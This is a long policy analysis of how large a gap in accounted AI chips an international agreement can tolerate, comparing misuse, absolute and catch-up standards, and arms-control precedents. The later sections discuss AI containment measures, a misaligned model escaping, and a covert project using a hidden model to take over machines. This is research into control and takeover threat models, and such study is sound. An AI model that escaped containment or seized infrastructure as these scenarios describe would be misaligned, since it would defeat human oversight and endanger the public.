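| The 2025 espionage campaign at its peak | 20 |
| A discovery like the HAWK attack | 19–830, for 60 hours |
| Reading the messages of 25 million phones | 290 |
| Daily conversations with 10 million people | 930 |
| Ten attacks on each of 10,000 networks | 900–2,600, for 180 days |
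| Watching a million cameras | 50,000–125,000 |
| One AI informant per 100 people in a country of 80 million | 160,000 |

Several of these rows depend on guesses about how many tokens a task takes, but no plausible correction would close a 20,000-fold gap. A country with several million cameras would need hundreds of thousands of chips to monitor all their feeds.

The smallest figures in the table can't help set a tolerance, because nobody expects inspectors to find every eight-chip server. The largest figures add little, because a tolerance of 64,000 H100e, which is enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, would already rule out most surveillance on that scale. Large cyber campaigns fall in between and would justify a tolerance of perhaps 1,000 to 2,500 H100e, somewhat below the 3,500 for heavy post-training.

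Even that number is more arbitrary than it looks. A project with half the chips needed for a pretraining run won't have a finished model by its deadline, but one with half the chips needed for a cyber campaign can still attack 5,000 networks. Negotiators would have to decide how much harm they could accept, and that harm would continue as long as the chips stayed hidden.

The compute needed for misuse would also keep falling as models became more efficient, so a tolerance that ruled out mass surveillance when the agreement began might permit it a few years later. The number of chips needed is roughly proportional to a model's active parameters. If a model with a tenth as many parameters could do the same work, the AI informants would need 16,000 H100e instead of 160,000.

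### Whether hidden chips are the constraint

Most of the documented attackers didn't use their own chips. The espionage group used ordinary commercial accounts, and the French-speaking activist operated for a month using access stolen from paying customers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. Misuse on this scale is a tiny share of the market. If the espionage campaign ran at 5,000 tokens a second, it would have used less than a millionth of the output that the world's Blackwell chips can produce with 25,000-token inputs. If anyone can buy or steal that much, a limit on unaccounted-for chips won't stop them.

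The reply is that providers monitor commercial use. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Its safeguards also restricted a researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu to its weakest models, which limited how much help they could give. A state that runs a model on its own chips has no provider to monitor or restrict it. AISI warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and run copies on private systems where they can't be monitored. Mali's platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

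A state gains something by escaping the provider, but perhaps less than this reply suggests. Monitoring is unreliable, and one reseller that served virologists was back within days of a ban. A state that leaves also gives up the best closed models unless it has stolen their weights, and NIST's results for Kimi K3 show that this can be a significant loss.

A larger difficulty is that a state can avoid using a provider without hiding any chips, by running an open model in a data centre it has declared to inspectors. The inspectors could check that the chips there weren't training a new model and still not know whether an agent was fixing software or breaking into a hospital's computers. Unless they also examined what the models were doing, a government could carry out every activity in the table on chips that were fully accounted for.

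## Whether chip accounting should leave misuse to other controls

If a government can attack foreign networks or spy on its citizens with chips that inspectors have already counted, lowering the tolerance for missing chips does little to stop it. One response is a frontier-only tolerance, based on how much compute it takes to advance AI through a large training run or secret automated research. Misuse would be left to the companies, police forces and security engineers who already deal with it.

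### Why leave misuse out

A tolerance low enough to prevent large cyber campaigns would be about 1,000 to 2,500 H100e, and nobody can currently count chips nearly that precisely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. That range is more than 500 times as wide as the higher tolerance. Inspectors with legal powers would do much better, but they would need to be hundreds of times more precise. Baker and colleagues also point out that verification often relies on random sampling and approximation, so a small violation can look like statistical noise.

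A low tolerance would also affect ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so inspectors trying to control tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that including consumer graphics cards would bring a "staggering number" of chips into an agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

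An agreement aimed at frontier training can mostly ignore consumer devices, because the chips in a training run have to exchange a lot of data (discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*). Plan A's designers estimate that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which no government could do secretly. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale and used specialised AI chips. Misuse is different because copies of a finished model can work separately. A gaming card can't hold the largest open models, but it can run a smaller one that writes convincing scam messages.

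Existing proposals lean towards the frontier-only view. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models made before the agreement, and Scher and colleagues explain that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. But they add that the halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because once such a system existed, governments would have to control inference as well.

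That condition looks less secure than when they wrote the draft in 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 for fear of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. If trends held, open models would be as capable as Fable within 6 to 12 months. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it wouldn't track down the existing ones. Helping hackers is still far from the catastrophe Scher and colleagues have in mind, but the case for ignoring inference weakens as open models improve.

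Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of chips used for months, which includes mass deployment, such as a large disinformation farm, and excludes only small-scale misuse. They see some benefit in the limit, since it restrains government overreach, but concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. In their view, rules on compute can't permanently stop a given capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms keep improving, but verification can let governments understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before everyone has them. IFP likewise recommends that the United States invest in resilience to AI as well as in monitoring compute. The case for the frontier-only view therefore depends on the defences that governments and companies build in the meantime.

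### What the other controls stop and miss

Cloud providers can check who rents their chips. In January 2026 the US government required such checks from chipmakers, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must check their customers and prove that those customers check their own. These checks make it harder for a criminal group to rent a thousand chips anonymously, and they give the police a name afterwards. A front company with good paperwork can still pass them. The smuggling that Epoch AI describes happened before these rules, but it shows how many chips can get past sales controls. Even when a provider knows who a customer is, it doesn't necessarily know what the customer is running.

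Monitoring by developers has caught some attackers, such as the 2025 espionage group, but the purpose of a request is often hard to judge. Harack and colleagues note that an attacker and a security engineer may send identical queries, which the model cannot distinguish without context.

Even when a developer notices something alarming, it has to decide what to do. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts didn't indicate a credible or imminent plan. Plan A proposes that consumer AI services retain no data, which might make monitoring harder still, because developers couldn't search past conversations to trace a campaign.

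Nobody monitors the users of a model whose weights are public, so its developer has to limit what it can do before releasing it. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model of about three trillion parameters (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

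Details in Maier (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, may explain why. The new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets much better at programming and at long tasks will probably get better at hacking too, even without training on examples of attacks. Harack and colleagues similarly worry that a model might work out something dangerous in biology or chemistry from widely known science.

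Anyone with the weights can also restore the missing material by fine-tuning. This takes few chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread. Removing data also hinders defenders, since security engineers write exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Still, a reduction of 9.5 percentage points may be enough to stop some unskilled attackers.

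DNA synthesis screening works regardless of which model someone used or where it ran. DNA suppliers that screen compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An amateur with excellent instructions from an AI would still have to get the DNA, and screening could stop the order. Screening fails if the supplier doesn't do it, if the dangerous sequence isn't one the supplier checks for, or if the person can make the DNA themselves. It also doesn't address other kinds of misuse.

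Faster software patching also works against every attacker, including a state with hidden chips, and defenders can use AI to find the flaws. But a patch only helps once hospitals, utilities and small firms install it, and it doesn't protect anyone whose password has been stolen. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems before AI has helped to secure them all. They also think some technologies will favour the attacker, and give biological weapons as a possible example.

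### States that run their own models

Customer checks and developer monitoring don't bind a state that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own data centre. Such a state can also restore the skills that Moonshot removed and make DNA in its own laboratories. Of the five controls, only patching would hinder it much, and only in cyberattacks. None of them would protect the state's own citizens from surveillance, because the government doing the spying would also have to enforce the rules.

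The best reason to keep misuse within chip accounting is that a state's supply of chips limits what it can do with a model, whoever made it. But a low tolerance for missing chips restricts a state only if it has to hide the chips it misuses, and at present it could use declared ones.

That would change if inspectors could check what declared chips were running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a way to do this. Devices on a data centre's network would record evidence of its computations, and the operator would commit to those records in advance. Inspectors would then have random samples of the records evaluated in an isolated facility. They could use this, for example, to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models and doesn't use them for forbidden purposes. A state that wanted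 to mount a large cyber campaign would then have to use hidden chips, and a tolerance of 1,000 to 2,500 would begin to matter.

Simpler checks probably wouldn't be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and inference, are too little information to rule out covert development or deployment. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but five years of serious effort would probably make verification possible.

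Political objections may last longer than the technical ones. The United States and China both spy on foreign networks, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors approve its operations. Harack and colleagues expect secrecy to hinder the regulation of AI-enabled weapons in a similar way, and they see only limited prospects for it even after five years of work. The frontier-only view leaves a serious gap, but a lower tolerance wouldn't close it until inspectors could verify how declared chips were used.

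### One tolerance or several

Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a country's chips. They think how worrying the other 20% should be depends on the political reasons for the agreement. An agreement with several purposes could therefore set several tolerances for unaccounted compute, just as nuclear safeguards have separate categories for plutonium and low-enriched uranium. Each tolerance would have its own detection time and response.

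Researchers have already proposed parts of such a scheme. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days of an agreement, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They worry that a staged approach would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could begin by asking for clarification, then investigate particular sites more closely or use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases they could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

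The following illustrative scheme combines these ideas with the numbers of chips needed for three dangerous activities. None of these researchers proposes it.

| Missing H100e | Enough for | Detect within | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 180 days | 90 days | Temporary shutdown of large clusters |
| 3,500 | Heavy post-training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 180 days | 90 days | Focused investigation |
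| 1,000 | A cyber campaign against 10,000 networks over 180 days | 30 days | Request for clarification |

Inspectors who took 90 days to detect a gap would catch either kind of training about halfway through. A cyber campaign does harm from the first day, so they would have to detect its gap sooner, even though it is the smallest and the hardest to find. Even after 30 days, the attackers would already have tried about 1,700 networks.

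The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose a country has 2 million H100e, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Suppose also that honest mistakes in its records follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 chips, or 0.1% of the stock, and that inspectors raise an alarm whenever the apparent gap exceeds the chosen threshold. An honest country would practically never exceed a threshold of 64,000 chips. It would exceed 3,500 in 4% of checks, or about once every six years with four checks a year. But it would exceed 1,000 in 31% of checks, or nearly four times a year with monthly checks. Reducing that 31% to 5% would require a standard deviation of about 600 chips, or 0.03% of the stock.

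These figures are optimistic. The thresholds should be somewhat lower than the amounts needed for each activity, which would cause more false alarms. Records accurate to 0.1% would also be remarkably good. Plan A predicts that 1.5% of chips will remain untraced, which would be 30,000 chips in this example. Both of the lower alarms would then sound at every check, and only the threshold of 64,000 would give inspectors useful information.

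Mild responses would reduce the harm from false alarms. A request for clarification means some paperwork for an honest country, and four a year might be bearable. But a state with a real covert project would get the same requests and could give the same explanations. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. With a threshold of 1,000, honest countries would often face those penalties too.

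The scheme would also require inspectors to complete a count every month instead of every three months, and each type of chip would need separate ratings for training and inference. Inspectors couldn't tell from the size of a gap what the missing chips were for, since 3,500 chips could be used to post-train a model or to attack some 35,000 networks. The parties would have to agree in advance which response applied, and they would have three numbers to argue about whenever technology changed.

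A separate threshold for misuse does not seem worthwhile under these conditions, because it would produce most of the false alarms and prevent little harm as long as states could misuse declared chips. Separate thresholds for pretraining and heavy post-training are more practical, if records can come close to 0.1% accuracy. Negotiators could add a threshold for misuse later if inspectors learned to verify what declared chips were running and could count the rest to within a few hundred.

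## Absolute danger or catching up with the permitted frontier

Setting the threshold at 64,000 H100e means treating a second GPT-6 Astra as dangerous, whoever trains it and however good other models have become. But if the agreement lets other developers move on to much stronger models, a state that secretly repeats that training run gets a model its rivals consider out of date. Whether those rivals should still worry depends on whether they fear the capability itself or the state catching up. An absolute standard bases the tolerance on the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, whatever models others have. A catch-up standard bases it on the compute needed to match or overtake the frontier that the agreement permits.

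### A formula for each standard

For the absolute standard, the conversion from FLOP to chips needs only a definite time limit:

absolute tolerance = F ÷ (10^15 × T)

A project needs F / (10^15 × T) H100e to reach the dangerous capability, where F is the FLOP required, 10^15 is the useful FLOP per second of one H100e, and T is the number of seconds before inspectors detect the project and someone stops it. The number of chips in the rest of the world doesn't matter. If F is 10^27 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, and T is 180 days, the project needs 64,000 H100e. If nobody ever detects the project, T is as long as the chips last, so with chips that last five years, about 6,300 H100e would be enough.

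The catch-up standard is a fraction of the compute behind the permitted frontier:

catch-up tolerance = f × C

C is the compute that the world's frontier developers would use for research in an unrestricted race. The fraction f is the share of C that a covert project needs to advance as fast as the permitted frontier does, so it depends on how much the agreement slows everyone else. Let s be the permitted pace as a share of the racing pace. A project with H hidden chips works at about (H ÷ C)^α of the racing pace, where α measures how much a shortage of chips slows research. It therefore keeps up when:

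f = s^(1/α)

If α is 0.5, which roughly reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimates, f is s squared, so when the agreement holds developers to a tenth of the racing pace, a project with 1% of the chips can keep up with them. The table sets C at 10 million H100e, about half of the stock that Epoch AI was trying to trace in 2026, and at 100 million, which the Plan A scenario assumes for 2029.

| Permitted pace compared with a race | f | Tolerance if C is 10 million H100e | Tolerance if C is 100 million H100e |
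|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| A tenth | 1% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| A thirtieth | 0.11% | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Complete halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the covert project starts from the same models as everyone else and uses no research published later. If it does use later research, the tolerance should be lower.

A catch-up standard is more lenient than an absolute one only if the permitted frontier moves quickly. With C at 10 million, it allows fewer than 64,000 chips once the permitted pace falls below about a twelfth of the racing pace. With C at 100 million, the threshold is about a fortieth. Under a complete halt, a covert project that makes any progress at all will eventually overtake everyone, so the formula gives a tolerance of zero, which no inspectorate could enforce. The parties would instead have to ask how far the project could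 get before someone found it or the agreement ended, which is the absolute standard again.

### The same chips by both measures

The 500,000 H100e that China hides in one branch of the Plan A scenario could do about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for about thirty training runs the size of Grok 4's, each taking less than 12 days. The project could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 33 minutes, and its chips are nearly eight times the absolute tolerance of 64,000 H100e. But they are only 0.25% of a world total of 200 million H100e, and by the catch-up standard the project would keep falling further behind as long as permitted developers advanced faster than about a fourteenth of the racing pace.

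It isn't obvious that C should cover the whole world's research compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But it argued that the relevant question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the best American one, not how many chips each country has in total. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 2% of China's estimated stock. On this view, C should be the leading developer's compute, which would make the catch-up tolerance several times smaller.

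CSIS also expected the number of chips needed to compete to rise. If training a single frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, a state can no longer compete by combining smuggled chips with older domestic ones. This is the simplest form of the catch-up argument, and it seems right about a state that wants to match the frontier. But larger frontier runs in 2030 would not increase the number of chips needed to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training.

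### A rising frontier and a long shutdown

Plan A relies heavily on catch-up reasoning. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate, and the resulting models would be available to everyone. A covert project would therefore gain an advantage only by exceeding the ceiling.

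When the AI Futures Project discussed its scenario online, one reader proposed almost the opposite, that governments destroy a large share of existing GPUs, along with the chip factories and lithography machines used to make them. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the agreement much less frightening.

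One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with covert projects. A project with 100,000 hidden GPUs wouldn't confer much geostrategic advantage under Plan A, but it might under a long shutdown. The author imagined the world in 2040, when people have learned to live without computers and negotiations about how to restart development are dragging on. By then the covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient as they were in 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years after that.

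The catch-up formula gives the same contrast. With C at 100 million H100e, a project with 100,000 H100e works at about a thirty-second of the racing pace. It would fall steadily behind developers allowed a tenth of the racing pace, but gain on developers who had stopped. Even so, the author didn't think the answer was obvious.

Plan A also includes a halt. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans and stay there until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, perhaps around 2040. During those years a covert project would gain on the permitted frontier just as it would in a shutdown. One author told a reader that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to better lie detectors and methods of verifying AI work without exposing its secrets.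 The author thought inspectors would very likely have found a project with 500,000 H100e even without this technology, but was less sure of that. So Plan A depends on catch-up reasoning while the ceiling is rising and mostly on detection once it stops.

### Would a hidden project survive a shutdown?

The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry replied to the author's example by arguing, among other things, that the United States and China wouldn't try to cheat, because governments willing to blow up their own lithography machines must be sincerely afraid of AI. Another commenter objected that frightened governments would agree on a lower cap and then cheat on that, because each country could still gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allowed. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. That is true,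 but an agreement that could rely on it would hardly need a tolerance for unaccounted compute.

The reader also thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover the project, and that other powers would very likely bomb it. If the chance is exactly 70% over ten years, spread evenly, it comes to about 11% a year. Spies would then have a 91% chance of catching a 20-year project, but only a 6% chance of catching a six-month project before it finished. Espionage therefore protects fairly well against a project that slowly overtakes a frozen frontier, but poorly against one with enough chips to reach something dangerous in a single run. Even for the ten-year project, a 30% chance of escaping notice is far too high if the result is superintelligence.

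Chip wear works in much the same way, and a shutdown makes its effect worse because no factory would be making replacements that a covert project could divert. But 100,000 H100e running for five years do 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, as much as 500,000 running for one year, or about sixteen times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A lack of spares would hurt a long research programme but do little to stop a state from training one very large model.

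The reader's most interesting reply was that a hidden model, even one better than anyone else's, wouldn't give the state power until the state used it to build robots, more chips and fleets of drones. In a world without advanced computing or robotics, other countries would notice the construction and bomb it. Plan A's world would already be full of robots, drones and data centres, so a covert project could plan how to move a few percent of the declared chips out of reach of attack, run its hidden model on them, and take over existing machines. The reader concluded that Plan A is the more vulnerable of the two.

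This turns the author's example around, and I find no good answer to it in the discussion as far as conventional military power goes.

The reader admitted one exception, a superintelligence able to build unbeatable weapons in a basement. Cyberattacks and pathogens are less exotic exceptions that matter more. Neither requires visible industry, because a cyberattack uses the victim's own computers and a pathogen can be made in an ordinary laboratory.

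### Which fears fit which standard

Military advantage fits the catch-up standard best because it is relative. A hidden model that helps design weapons is less useful to its owner if the other side has a better one. Even so, the tolerance should have a margin, because a lead can grow. Astral Codex Ten describes an American economy growing 150% a year beside a Chinese one growing 100%. After ten years, the first would have grown about nine times as much as the second. If a small lead in AI compounded like that, a covert project could do lasting harm even if it overtook the permitted frontier only briefly.

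Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement based entirely on this fear. The United States and China keep developing AI without a cap, but they must declare large training runs in advance so that neither takes the other by surprise. Daley thinks this agreement is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would last. If a large enough lead were decisive, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

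Loss of control should be judged by an absolute standard, because a rival's progress changes neither a misaligned system's goals nor its developer's ability to contain it. Under Plan A, permitted models would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did. The plan's designers expect such measures to contain AI about as capable as the best humans, but not a superintelligence. A covert project would probably have few of these protections and couldn't ask foreign AIs to watch its models, so its model could be more dangerous than the permitted ones even if it were several years behind them.

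A rising permitted frontier would help with defence, because better models could find an escaped system's intrusions or repair the software it was trying to exploit. But this depends on the permitted models being trustworthy, and on defenders getting the repairs installed everywhere that matters. A world with more robots and data centres would also give an escaped system more to seize.

Biological weapons fit the absolute standard too, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen stays just as useful when someone else trains a better one. Models may already have passed this threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that by late 2025, AI companies had begun to acknowledge that they couldn't rule out substantial help to novices. The absolute standard is right in principle, but such help takes so few chips that the resulting tolerance is too small to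 enforce.

An agreement meant to address both loss of control and military advantage needs the lower of the two tolerances. Under Plan A's assumptions for 2029, with permitted developers at a tenth of the racing pace, the absolute tolerance is lower, at 64,000 H100e compared with a million for catching up. The absolute tolerance assumes that a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's is dangerous, which nobody has shown. If a run has to be twenty times larger to be dangerous, the absolute tolerance rises to about 1.3 million H100e and the catch-up tolerance becomes the lower one.

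### Preventing superintelligence or preventing any advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in explaining its FLOP limits, describes a related choice between preventing superintelligence and preventing AI from advancing past the models that exist when an agreement begins. Someone worried about job losses might want the second, since even a slightly better model could put many people out of work. The institute aims to prevent superintelligence, and keeps its cap below the frontier only as a precaution.

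The two aims lead to different tolerances. Preventing superintelligence requires an absolute standard, for which F is unknown. Preventing any advance requires a catch-up standard with the frontier frozen, which has the great advantage that everyone can see where the line is. But this standard is very strict, because a state that already had the best weights could cross the line by improving them slightly through post-training. The tolerance would therefore be closer to the few thousand chips needed for heavy post-training than to the 64,000 needed for a new model.

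The difference is easy to miss because the draft agreement bans new training above 10^24 FLOP but allows continued use of older models that took far more. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. If it uses the methods available when the agreement began, the model will probably be weaker than ones its citizens may legally run. This serious breach would then achieve nothing by the catch-up standard, and by the absolute standard it would matter only if a model of that size can be dangerous in a way that the older models aren't, for example because the state has found better algorithms.

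The institute's precaution makes sense for a cap, since a cap that is too low deprives the world of some useful AI but can be raised later. The precaution is harder to apply to a tolerance, because a tolerance smaller than the errors in the records is of little use.

A fixed ceiling also lets trailing companies catch up. One reader of Plan A asked how American companies would keep their lead if everyone stopped at the level of Claude Mythos, since Chinese companies could presumably keep working until they reached it. The reader feared that if the agreement then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to create superintelligence instead of one. This is a danger under an absolute standard, because every laboratory that catches up has less far to go to reach F, but not under a catch-up standard, because nobody has passed the permitted frontier.

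### What counted as a significant violation

Arms control has used both standards. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is absolute. It applies to countries that have promised to have no nuclear weapons, and it doesn't change with the size of the American or Russian arsenal. By contrast, the United States considered a treaty with the Soviet Union effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

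Paul Nitze, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, is usually credited with this test. He presented it to the Senate in 1988, during the debate on the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* applied much the same test to that treaty and added that the ability to detect and respond to a violation also discourages the other side from attempting one. After the Cold War, the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) used a version of the test for a treaty on long-range weapons.

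Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on what the other side is allowed to have. If two countries have 10,000 warheads each, 100 hidden ones add 1% to an arsenal that could already destroy the enemy. If an agreement has cut both to 100, the same hidden warheads double one side's force. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from a Swedish peace research institute, therefore concluded that verification didn't need to be very strict in the military stand-off of the time. Hidden chips are likewise less significant when the permitted frontier is large, and more significant under a shutdown.

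Critics of the military significance test thought it gave governments an excuse to overlook cheating. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, said American policy falsely assumed that secret violations bring no important advantage. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave the SS-25 missile as an example, though Moscow described the SS-25 as a permitted upgrade of an older missile. The radar station at Krasnoyarsk was a clearer treaty breach but could do little to help shoot down American missiles. The test would have let the radar pass, although a government that broke one rule openly might be more likely to break others in secret.

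According to SIPRI's book, verification does little to deter a country from stretching the limits slightly to see how others react. A published tolerance for missing chips would encourage this kind of testing.

The second half of the test, detecting a violation in time to respond, is harder to meet for AI. If the permitted frontier is large and the fear is military, the other side can respond by speeding up its own work on chips it already has, but it couldn't do this after the chip industry had been dismantled. China's effort to build its own advanced lithography machine suggests how long rebuilding might take. A commenter on Plan A dated the start of that work to about 2019 and cited reports of a prototype in 2025 and a target of working chips by 2028. China also had the help of former ASML employees and suppliers that were still in business. A country that discovered a covert project during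 such a shutdown would have to stop it by pressure or force, because it couldn't catch up in time.

Nobody can offset a loss of control by building a matching system, since that would only create a second dangerous AI. The response has to come before the model is finished. Daley argues that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. With 500,000 H100e, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 23 days. Inspectors who counted chips every 90 days could easily discover that chips were missing only after someone had moved the weights elsewhere.

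### Three inspections or seven

Under the military test, someone still has to decide what is significant. SIPRI observed that governments argue about this internally as well as with each other. Daley's example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists in 1963 couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than figures derived by experts, and each extra visit also gave inspectors another opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

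Technical facts did limit the argument. A country could cheat by muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, but how much this mattered depended on assumptions about the geology, the construction work and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

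Daley expects the same fight over compute, and each side could choose the standard that suits it. A government that wanted no agreement could insist on an absolute standard and assume that nobody would find the project for five years, which gives a tolerance of 6,300 H100e. A government that planned to cheat could argue that its rivals' permitted progress made a gap of a million H100e harmless. Both calculations would be correct on their own assumptions.

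Some of those assumptions can be tested before anyone negotiates. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants an equivalent for AI that works in much shorter cycles and begins, if necessary, with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. It would measure what monitoring can detect, how quickly, and what secrets monitoring reveals. Such tests could narrow the range for T considerably. They would narrow the range for F less, because nobody can safely train a superintelligence to find out how much compute it takes.

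## How better algorithms shrink the significant quantity over time

Even if negotiators knew exactly how much compute a dangerous model takes, their figure would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Better data and better methods both raise what researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then:

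significant quantity after t years = starting quantity ÷ g^t

Repeating a run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days takes 32,000 H100e. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by 3 each year (g = 3), the same capability takes about 130 H100e after five years and less than one after ten. If g is 1.5, it takes about 4,200 after five years and 550 after ten. The starting quantity matters much less than g. At g = 3, starting from the 64,000 H100e of GPT-6 Astra's run would delay reaching each quantity by less than eight months.

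The ten-year figure for g = 3 is too extreme to take literally. It implies that someone could match Grok 4 with 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the MIRI draft lets anyone use without monitoring, and could do so on a single chip that probably couldn't hold the model in memory. The formula assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that it helps small runs as much as large ones, and that a covert project learns of every improvement immediately. The second assumption is seriously disputed, and whether the third holds depends on the agreement.

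### How fast training has become more efficient

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for more every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months corresponds to g = 2.8, five months to 5.3, and 14 months to 1.8. After five years, the original 32,000 chips would shrink to 8 with a five-month halving time and to 1,600 with a 14-month one.

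The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes steady exponential progress. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which algorithms change how steeply performance rises with scale, and these fitted the data almost as well.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that alternative. They removed innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for other innovations brought the total to a factor of about 76, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

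Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to typical 2023 budgets of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

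This matters because the formula assumes that the covert project trains with less compute every year. If new algorithms help mainly in large runs, they help the project less as its runs get smaller, and the significant quantity shrinks more slowly. But the models in these experiments were very small, with at most 29 million parameters, and a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times as large as the 2023 budgets, so a covert project at the cap would get the full benefit of both changes. Scale dependence protects the agreement only from algorithms that need even larger runs, and these experiments can't show how common those are.

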